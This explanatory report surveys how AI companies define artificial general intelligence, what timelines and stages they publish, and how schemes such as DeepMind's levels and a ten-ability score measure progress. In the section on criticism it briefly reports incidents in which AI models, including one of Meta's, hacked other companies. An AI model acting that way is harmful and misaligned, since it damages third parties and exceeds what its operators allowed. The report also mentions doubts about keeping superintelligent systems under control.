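# Company roadmaps to artificial general intelligence and the technical gaps they name

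## What separates narrow AI from general AI, and what counts as a roadmap?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, such as reading, calculating, planning and learning. Engineers build or train narrow AI for one task or family of tasks. All the famous AI successes of the twentieth century were narrow, and AGI was a fringe ambition for most of that time. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, describes AGI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organizations. Some of those organizations have published stages, dates or lists of missing abilities, and people tend to call any such document a roadmap.

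### Breadth and depth

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could only play chess. An image classifier, which attaches a label such as "cat" or "fracture" to a picture, may work faster than any person but can't do other tasks either. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can write an essay, translate a letter, fix a computer program and explain a joke, though the models of 2023 did many of these things badly.

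These three systems differ in both performance and generality, so they can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines performance as how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality as the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance. The paper rates Deep Blue at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, but narrow. Stockfish, a later chess program, outperforms every human and is still narrow. The ChatGPT of 2023 is classed as general, at a level equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better, with higher ratings for short essays and simple code. Chess programs therefore improved without becoming more general. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) gives a plainer example of superhuman performance without generality,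 a pocket calculator.

Specializing was a sensible choice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), another Google DeepMind paper, says that specialization made progress tractable, and Deep Blue is its best example.

Not everyone agrees that language models count as general AI. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an IBM explainer, describe nearly all current AI as narrow. They argue that a language model learns one job, predicting the next word, and that its other uses are all adjacent to that job. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that this job is special. Predicting text well takes grammar and considerable knowledge about the world, so there is no obvious limit to what a user can ask for. On breadth alone, Agüera y Arcas seems to have the stronger argument, because the task a system was trained on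 doesn't settle what it can do, and almost anything people write down is adjacent to next-word prediction.

A simple split between narrow and general AI is too coarse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports this criticism from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), which proposes five grades of generality based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. The Legg-Hutter score, which Genewein and colleagues use as their theoretical grounding, expresses a similar idea mathematically. It defines intelligence as a system's average performance over every task a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on simpler tasks, meaning those a shorter program can describe. A chess program would excel at a tiny fraction of these tasks and fail the rest, so its average would be very low. Nobody can run the full test, but it treats intelligence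 as a continuous scale, on which "AGI" is a threshold that someone chooses to set near the human level.

### How a language model works

Most of the published plans are written for readers who already know how current models work. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training a model means changing its weights.

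The first and largest phase is pretraining. The network predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the true continuation slightly more likely. The algorithm repeats this an enormous number of times. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks without needing worked examples to copy, such as mathematics problems with answers that a program can check, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more frequent.

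After training, the weights normally stay fixed. Everything a user provides, such as a question, a document or the earlier part of a conversation, goes into the context window. This window is the limited amount of material that the model can process at one time.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using the result of each step, such as a web search or running some code, to choose the next. To do this, a model needs a harness, the surrounding software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) point out that the intelligence people attribute to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because developers often keep the inner workings private and it may not be possible to separate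 the parts. But they concede that a system with internet access may answer a history question by looking it up, in which case the test measures search rather than memory. When a list names an ability that AI lacks, that ability can therefore be missing from the model but present in the product.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) names several whose scores are cited as evidence for or against general intelligence, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming exercises). If the questions have leaked into the training data, a high score may reflect little more than recall. Burnell and colleagues therefore want private test questions and outside auditors.

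### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud worried that automated arms production would destabilize relations between rival states. He used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could take over wherever industry or the military would otherwise need a human mind. These systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people in jobs from running a mine to planning a battle.

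The name spread through a separate coinage. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Ben Goertzel recalls that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the other options less. "Strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy, the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, and its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a disparaging label for Deep Blue. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date the coinage to 2001 and the book to 2007, while Goertzel dates the book to 2005.

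Gubrud's definition emphasizes replacing human labor, while Goertzel and Pennachin's book emphasizes learning. The book defines general AI as systems with some self-understanding and self-control that can solve complex problems in many settings and learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were created. Both ideas are still in use, and they imply different goals.

### Three families of definition

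AGI has no agreed definition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists sample definitions ranging from intelligence that is flexible and about as reliable as a person's to AI that beats the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. Most of the definitions that matter for the companies' plans are economic, cognitive or learning-based.

The best-known economic definition of AGI is in OpenAI's Charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues like that this definition concerns what a system can do, regardless of how it works inside, and that one can try to measure economic value. But they point out that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price. They also note that if the test is how much work AI has taken over, a law that keeps AI out of courtrooms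 would delay AGI without changing the technology. They suggest judging a system by what it could do, whether or not it is deployed.

Cognitive definitions compare machines with human mental abilities and leave out the economy. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". It divides these into ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and visual processing, taken from a theory that psychologists built on a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, so excelling at one cannot make up for lacking another.

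Even closely related papers differ on which humans set the standard for AGI. Genewein and colleagues put AGI at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks and equate this with the "Competent" level of Morris and colleagues. But Morris and colleagues measure only against adults who already have the skill in question. The median adult can hardly draft a contract, whereas the median lawyer does it for a living, so the two standards are far apart despite the shared label. Burnell and colleagues use a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

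Learning-based definitions put less weight on what a system can already do. Morris and colleagues quote the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who describes AGI as AI that has no fixed specialty and can learn as wide a variety of tasks as a person can. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) adds efficiency, defining intelligence as how well a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into new skill. The case for this view is that a developer can produce skill with enough training data. A machine that has practiced every question on an exam may do very well and still be unable to answer a new one. The case against it, at least for someone planning a business or a labor policy, is that AI's effects on the world depend heavily on what it can do, however inefficiently it learned.

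So a single system could meet one kind of definition and fail another. A model trained at vast expense on every common office job, one after another, might satisfy OpenAI's Charter but do poorly by Chollet's measure. A system that learned new skills as fast as a bright teenager, but knew as little as one, would have the opposite result. Musser notes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Readers can therefore learn very little from a predicted date for AGI unless it comes with a definition.

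### Five kinds of document

A useful definition of a roadmap is a public document that names AGI or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people in almost every field) as a goal and gives stages, dates or methods for reaching it, or the gaps that remain. In practice, the word covers mission statements, dated targets, sequences of stages, lists of gaps and research programmes, and one web page may contain several of these.

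A mission statement declares a company's purpose. OpenAI's Charter, for example, says that the company will try to build AGI and that the timeline "remains uncertain". This tells readers the company's goals and public commitments, which is useful if its later conduct is questioned. But it doesn't explain how the company plans to build AGI, so a mission statement alone is not really a roadmap, though people often cite it as one.

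A dated target can still be hard to assess if its milestone is vague. In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), gave as their "internal belief" that by March 2028 AI systems working alongside the company's researchers may do "a significant fraction" of its research. They don't define "significant" with a number, and they say only that this "may" happen, so a wide range of outcomes in March 2028 would count as success. The milestone is also about automating research, which is not the same as AGI under the company's own Charter.

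A set of stages, such as the levels that Morris and colleagues modeled on the standard grades of self-driving cars, gives people a shared way to describe where a system stands today. It doesn't show how long the next level will take to reach, which could be one year or thirty, and Morris and colleagues warn that progress between levels may be uneven. They also leave open which tasks belong in the test and what share of them a system must pass, so two evaluators could reasonably place the same model at different levels.

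Lists of gaps are easier to check, because a reader can take each missing ability and ask whether newer systems have it. The ten-part score of Hendrycks and colleagues works as such a list, since a low mark shows where a model falls short. The ten mental faculties of Burnell and colleagues, who hope their framework will serve as a "practical roadmap", would work the same way once somebody has run the tests. But a list cannot establish that it is complete. A system might close every gap on it and still fail at ordinary work for a reason nobody listed, and Burnell and colleagues accept that the link between their faculties and real-world performance still needs evidence. Naming a gap also does not show how hard it will be to close.

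A research programme would set out which questions need answers and how to find them. It is the only one of these documents that deals with method, and good examples are scarce. Genewein and colleagues come close. They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence (more computing power and data, new algorithms, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and AI that improves AI), then discuss what might obstruct each route and what research would reduce the uncertainty. For example, they suggest measuring how the ability of a group of AI systems grows with its size. But their report leaves out the stage before AGI, where most companies say they are. The companies may not publish much more detail themselves. OpenAI already expected in its Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research.

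## Which companies say they are pursuing AGI, and what have they promised?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek all name AGI as a goal. Meta, Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence prefer "superintelligence", each with a different adjective, and Anthropic uses its own term. These statements also differ in weight. A charter or published plan is what a company has agreed to say about itself, while a chief executive's answer in an interview may reflect only what that person thought at the time. Many of the best-known dates come from interviews.

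### OpenAI

OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, dates from 2018, before the public used any of the company's products. It includes a promise more specific than most made by AI companies. OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it committed to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, and it would presumably judge for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious enough.

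OpenAI's later documents put less emphasis on AGI. *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) doesn't use the term. It describes systems as "80% of the way to an AI researcher", predicts that AI will make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, and treats the risks of "superintelligent systems" as potentially catastrophic. The Charter mentions AGI about a dozen times, but *Our principles* (Altman, April 2026) mentions it twice, once to restate the mission and once to refer to other companies' "AGI efforts". Altman's main concern there is whether a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold that power in a decentralized way. He wants to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible.

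The June 2026 plan by Altman and Pachocki is the fullest statement so far. It divides the company's history into phases. In the first, OpenAI did research toward AGI. In the second, it became a product company and learned from how people used its systems. The "third phase", now beginning, is about making advanced AI abundant, cheap, safe and easy enough for everyone to use. The plan has three goals:

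- build an automated AI researcher, meaning a system that speeds up and increasingly automates research while people can still steer it
- accelerate the economy, and share the gains widely
- give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI"

Only the first goal has a date, March 2028, which is stated as a belief. It also has something close to a method. Altman and Pachocki expect that within a few years, AI that does AI research will determine the pace of progress. They add that alignment, making AI systems do what people intend, is itself a hard research problem, and that their staff will need AI systems to test ideas and find mistakes.

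The third goal is the most puzzling. If "AGI" keeps its Charter meaning, OpenAI plans to give every person a system that does most paid work better than people do. Yet Altman and Pachocki also write that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", and their examples of what AI can help with include medical bills and starting a small business. They see people's long-term role as deciding what is worth doing. The two positions are compatible, because people don't have to give a system every job it can do. Even so, either "AGI" has a weaker meaning in the plan than in the Charter, or the plan implies a far larger upheaval in work than those examples suggest. TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* makes the related complaint that promising AGI for everyone assumes people agree on what AGI is.

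### Google DeepMind

DeepMind set out in 2010 to build general AI systems and later merged with Google Brain, another Google AI lab. On its "about" page, Google DeepMind presents AGI as where AI is ultimately heading and predicts one of the greatest transformations in history. The page doesn't define AGI or give a date for it. The company's mission statement, on the page for its video *Finding humour in AI*, is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" and does not mention AGI.

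The company's researchers have disclosed much more than the company does on its official pages. Several widely used definitions and measuring schemes came from Google DeepMind papers. In one of the latest, Burnell and colleagues complain that the field still has no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI.

On 16 September 2026 Google and Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI and its effects on society. Its managing editor is Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to Goertzel and is now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist. He directs the institute with Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chair, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) reports that the institute aims to make complex academic research accessible to the public and to show a range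 of views. The first essays covered subjects including economic policy and keeping AI systems' written reasoning open to inspection.

*Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the three directors define AGI in the launch essay as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. They concede that today's systems fail at some basic tasks, but "expect those gaps to be closed soon". Because the definition requires all of these capabilities, a system could meet the median-person standard of Genewein and colleagues and still not qualify. Legg separately told the *Financial Times* that it was too early to say AGI had arrived.

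It isn't clear how much of this is company policy. The DeepMind Institute calls its essays "conversation starters" and says they shouldn't be read as Google's official view. That disclaimer is reasonable for an essay by a staff researcher or a visiting philosopher, but it is harder to accept for one signed by the company's chair and its chief AGI scientist, who seem best placed to speak for Google DeepMind on AGI.

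### Meta and Microsoft

Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in January 2024 that the company would build "general intelligence". In a July 2025 letter, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg says developing superintelligence is now in sight*, he wrote of "superintelligence" instead and reported glimpses of Meta's AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably. At the time, Meta was hiring researchers from OpenAI, Google and Apple with pay packages reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

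In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg writes that people will be able to use "superintelligence beyond human capacity" in "the next few years". He mainly explains "personal superintelligence" by describing products. He says everyone will have an agent that works around the clock on their health, finances and hobbies, a tutor with a doctorate in every subject, and tools for starting businesses. There will be free versions for billions of people, and those who want more computing power will bid for it in an auction. Some of this would need extraordinary AI, such as systems that test and refine scientific hypotheses over weeks or months, but other parts don't need superintelligence. For example, Zuckerberg's own agent already watches him exercise and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter.

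Microsoft started late because its partnership with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI by itself and, as Fortune (2025) reported, had capped the size of the models it could train. A new agreement lifted the restriction, and in November 2025 Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division and a co-founder of DeepMind.

Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, describes AGI as the point at which AI matches human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as performance far beyond that. He rejects the idea of a "race to AGI" and instead wants to build "humanist superintelligence", which he describes as very advanced AI that always serves people, has limits on its autonomy, and tends to specialize in one domain. His leading example is medicine, where he expects a "medical superintelligence" within a few years. A Microsoft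 system called MAI-DxO had solved 85% of a set of difficult diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20% at best.

Such a system would be superhuman but narrow, like the chess engine Stockfish. Suleyman prefers this approach on safety grounds because he thinks a series of specialized systems would be easier to contain. He says that no developer, researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer to how anyone could guarantee control over a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. As Microsoft uses the term, "superintelligence" can refer to something less general than what OpenAI means by "AGI".

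Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in September 2026 that any superintelligence must stay under human control and help humanity (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). At a conference that December, Suleyman said he expected models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*). His 2025 essay gives no date for general superintelligence.

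### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mostly avoids the term AGI. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes "powerful AI" instead because he finds "AGI" imprecise and thinks it has gathered too much science fiction and hype. He defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and able to carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks without supervision. Its owners could run millions of copies at once, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times faster than a person. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

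Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or take much longer. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House in a formal document that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away. He also described a feedback loop in which Claude writes much of the code used to build its successors, which is the closest he comes to naming a method. By September 2026 he was calling for the industry to slow its releases of the most capable models, though not to pause them. Legg called that idea "worth considering".

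Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the aim of understanding the universe. That aim doesn't specify what an AI must be able to do, so it can't be used to measure progress toward AGI. The AGI claims come from Musk himself, who in October 2025 put the chance that the company's planned Grok 5 model would reach AGI at 10% and rising. By AGI he meant an AI able to do anything a person with a computer can do. The company's most visible strategy is scale, through very large computing clusters in Memphis.

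Safe Superintelligence has the shortest statement. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it with two partners in June 2024, and they announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". They said they would advance safety and capabilities together, keeping safety ahead, and sell nothing until then. The announcement didn't define superintelligence or give a date or technical plan. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever guessed that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away.

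### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai

Chinese companies describe their goals in similar terms. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a July 2024 interview with the outlet Waves that AGI was the company's goal and might take two, five or ten years, but would come within our lifetimes. He named three bets: mathematics and code, which suit machine learning because a program can check the answers; models that handle images and sound as well as text; and language itself. He is one of the few executives to have connected the goal to research directions.

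Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, made AGI part of the company's public strategy in a speech at its cloud conference in September 2025. He said AGI was certain and only a beginning, and that the final aim was artificial superintelligence, which would surpass people in every area and improve itself. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years to cloud and AI infrastructure. The company sells cloud computing, so a strategy that requires a lot of it suits its business whether or not Wu is right about superintelligence.

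Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The technical report on its GLM-4.5 model (2025) associates AGI with human-level cognitive ability across many domains, which requires problem-solving, generalization and self-improvement. The company's approach was to combine reasoning, programming and agent skills in a single model. This goal is less ambitious than those in Wu's speech, but it is specific enough for an engineer to act on.

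### The statements side by side

The table gives each company's goal in the words of the company or its leaders. The dates are beliefs or estimates, and the table marks those that come only from an executive's essay or remarks.

| Company | Word for the goal | Definition | Target | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI, "personal AGI" | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Automated AI researcher; faster economy; AGI for everyone | March 2028 for "a significant fraction" of research; none for AGI | AI that does AI research alongside staff |
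| Google DeepMind | AGI | All cognitive capabilities of the human brain (institute essay) | AI that benefits humanity | Remaining gaps closed "soon" (institute essay) | None on its "about" page |
| Anthropic | Powerful AI | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields; works alone for days or weeks (Amodei) | A safe transition to such AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 (company, 2025); perhaps one to two years (Amodei, January 2026) | AI that helps build its successors (Amodei) |
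| Meta | Personal superintelligence | "Beyond human capacity" | A capable agent for everyone | "The next few years" (Zuckerberg) | Systems that improve themselves (2025 letter) |
| Microsoft | Humanist superintelligence | Very advanced AI that always serves people | Specialized systems, such as medical ones | A few years for medicine; 2028 at the latest for exceeding human performance (Suleyman's remark) | Specialization, with limits on autonomy |
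| xAI | Understanding the universe; AGI (Musk) | Anything a person with a computer can do (Musk) | Scientific understanding | 10% chance with Grok 5 (Musk) | Very large computing clusters |
| Safe Superintelligence | Safe superintelligence | None | A single product | Five to twenty years for human-like learning (Sutskever) | Safety and capabilities developed together |
| DeepSeek | AGI | None | AGI itself | Two, five or ten years (Liang) | Mathematics and code; images and sound; language |
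| Alibaba | AGI, then artificial superintelligence | Superintelligence surpasses people across the board (Wu) | Superintelligence | None | Large models, cloud infrastructure, self-improvement |
| Z.ai | AGI | Human-level cognitive ability across domains | One model with many skills | None | Joint training in reasoning, programming and agent tasks |

The method column is the weakest because most entries give a direction, such as self-improvement or more computing power, but omit what the company would have to discover. The definitions are also hardly comparable. OpenAI's is about the value of work, Google DeepMind's is about the brain, and Microsoft's is mainly about whom the AI serves.

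The entries for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba all include AI that helps build better AI. This is the closest thing to a shared plan among companies that disagree on most other questions, including whether to publish their models.

### Why the words changed

Until about 2024, AGI was the usual name for the goal. Then "superintelligence" spread. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, as Wiggers (2025) reported in *OpenAI is turning its attention to ‘superintelligence’*. Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba adopted the word later that year. AGI is still in use, however. OpenAI's April 2026 principles mention superintelligence, but its June plan drops the word and brings back AGI as something personal, alongside the automated researcher.

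The companies have given several reasons. Amodei thinks AGI is a bad term. Suleyman is tired of "endlessly debating capabilities or timing" and would rather discuss what the technology is for. Another reason is that AGI no longer seems far enough away to serve as the final goal. Genewein (2026) argues in *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, that the period beyond AGI is turning from philosophical speculation into a matter for experiments and policy.

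The complaint about vagueness is justified, but "superintelligence" is at least as vague, because anyone unsure what counts as human level, or on which tasks, will be no surer about what lies far beyond it. "Automated AI researcher" is an improvement, because an outsider could in principle count the research tasks a system completes and compare the number with last year's.

Contracts may also have played a part. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes a report by the news site The Information that the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as systems that could outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also earn early investors their maximum returns, around $100 billion or more. Wiggers adds that Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI in this sense. Until the two companies renegotiated these terms,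 Microsoft couldn't pursue AGI, and OpenAI couldn't treat a declaration of AGI as a purely scientific matter. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) presents Microsoft's new goal as even more ambitious than the AGI it had agreed not to pursue.

Critics see these promises as marketing. TechRadar says OpenAI's June plan reads more like public relations because OpenAI published it on the day it confidentially filed to go public. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) sums up the April principles as less about AGI and more about power, and finds their tone more conciliatory and more political than the Charter's. Meta has drawn harsher criticism. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500 Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* argues that Zuckerberg writes such essays to serve his own company, in this case by defending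 it against a general backlash to AI. A blog post, *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, offers a more specific theory, that Zuckerberg presents a technically possible future as imminent, which persuades shareholders to be patient about enormous bets. It cites the metaverse, his earlier bet on virtual worlds, as the precedent.

Most of these executives probably mean roughly what they say and also know that it helps them raise money. The timing of their statements is weak evidence about motive, since a company about to sell shares has good reason to explain its plans whether or not it believes in them. OpenAI also named AGI as its goal years before it had shareholders of this kind to impress. And Suleyman's admission that nobody knows how to guarantee control of a superintelligence would be an odd thing to say if he only wanted to promote his company.

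The better criticism, whatever their motives, is that Altman and Zuckerberg both present a choice between superintelligence in a few hands and superintelligence for everyone, distributed by their own company. That would give people access to the AI but not control over it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman omits a third possibility, a market with many competing providers. The blog post on Meta lists others, such as independent audits, liability for harm and regulation of high-risk uses. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agrees with Zuckerberg that open-source AI matters, but told Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, that if everyone used Meta's systems, only Meta would benefit.

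Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, objects to the goal itself. After several incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, hacked other companies, he asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. He wants governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development and favors controllable tools over systems that replace people.

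### Promises, beliefs and remarks

These documents contain few outright promises. No company in the table has committed to delivering AGI by a certain date or said what it would do if it missed a target date. The firmer commitments are about the companies' conduct. According to PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's independent board, rather than Zuckerberg, will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether the company follows them. Outsiders could eventually check at least part of this.

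One of Altman's five principles for OpenAI is adaptability, meaning that the company will update its positions as it learns more and be open about when, how and why its operating principles change. He gives the example of periods when it might have to give users less freedom for the sake of society's resilience. This flexibility is sensible given how much uncertainty the company faces, but it means that outsiders can't treat the principles as fixed terms.

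OpenAI's promise in its Charter to stop competing would apply to Anthropic only if OpenAI accepted that Anthropic was close to AGI, thought it more likely than not to succeed and considered it a safety-conscious project. In January 2026 Amodei thought that powerful AI might be one to two years away, which is within the Charter's two-year window. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, but neither the April principles nor the June plan repeats the promise. Altman and Pachocki instead call for an international organization that could coordinate the leading AI efforts and, when necessary, slow all of them down.

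## How do companies divide the route into stages and measure progress?

A promise that takes effect when a project nears AGI, like the one in OpenAI's Charter, is useful only if people can tell how close the project is. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published levels for sorting AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues, most of whom work at universities and nonprofits rather than AI companies, give each system a percentage. Google DeepMind's newest scheme compares a system with a sample of people, one mental ability at a time.

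### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI showed its levels to employees at a company meeting in July 2024. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the definitions:

1. Chatbots: AI that can converse
2. Reasoners: human-level problem-solving
3. Agents: systems that can take actions
4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization

Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving* describes a reasoner as a system that handles basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools, and an agent as one that can spend several days acting for a user. Executives told the staff that OpenAI was on level 1 and close to level 2. The executives had drawn up the levels themselves, and the company described them as a work in progress.

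Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that AGI isn't on OpenAI's list of levels. OpenAI might declare AGI at level 5, at level 4 once a system had helped invent a cure for cancer, or at a level 6 that it hadn't announced. A level 5 AI can do the work of an organization, which is more than any one person can do, so if AGI means matching a person, it must come below level 5.

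The definitions are also loose. OpenAI said in *GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 announcement, that the model of that name had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. That sounds like level 4, but a search engine also aids invention, and the list has no test or pass mark for how much help is enough.

The levels seem to be ordered by ambition, which is not quite the same as difficulty. They also describe different kinds of thing: a way of communicating, a standard of problem-solving, a length of unsupervised work, a type of result and a role in the economy. A system could plausibly help with a proof without being able to run someone's errands for several days, so level 4 doesn't require level 3. Goldman thought OpenAI might keep its progress quiet and then announce that it had skipped a level or two.

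### Google DeepMind's grid

In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed the Levels of AGI, a grid that classifies systems by performance and generality (narrow or general). Level 0 is software without AI. A level 1 ("Emerging") system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Levels 2 to 4 are defined by percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill: the 50th for "Competent", the 90th for "Expert" and the 99th for "Virtuoso". A level 5 ("Superhuman") system outperforms everyone.

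A narrow system only has to reach the threshold at its own task. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the grid's examples, which include the grammar checker Grammarly as a narrow Expert. A general system has to reach the threshold on most of a wide range of mental tasks. *Defining AI Agents* notes that the ability to act physically adds to a system's generality but isn't required for it. No general system had passed level 1 when the paper came out.

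Percentiles clearly improve on OpenAI's wording because researchers can measure them, but even papers that restate the grid classify the same systems differently. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* rates AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as "Virtuoso", while *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates it as superhuman. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* classifies current systems as "Competent" narrow AI, while *Characterizing AI Agents* classifies them as "Emerging AGI". Some of these differences probably come from careless reading, but they are a bad sign for a scheme meant to give people a shared vocabulary.

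DeepMind's levels are ordered by definition, since a system that outperforms 90% of skilled adults also outperforms 50% of them. A developer could still skip level 2 by going from level 1 to level 3 in one release. The steps also needn't be equally hard. Going from not speaking a language to being an average translator may be much harder than going from average to excellent.

Breadth may be the harder problem. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, because today's models already outperform humans at many tasks and lack only generality. Such a system could stay at level 1 for years because of a few weak areas, then rise several levels once its developer fixed them. The grid would show almost none of its progress during those years.

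### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the 10 points for each ability among narrower skills, and a system that scores 100 in total counts as AGI. The psychological theory they use, Cattell-Horn-Carroll, is the basis for most modern IQ tests.

On-the-spot reasoning, for example, is worth 10 points: 2 for deduction, 4 for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), 2 for working out what other people know or believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. One test of adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule and is told only whether each attempt was right. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, scored 7, with half marks for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest.

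| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
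| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things lastingly | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

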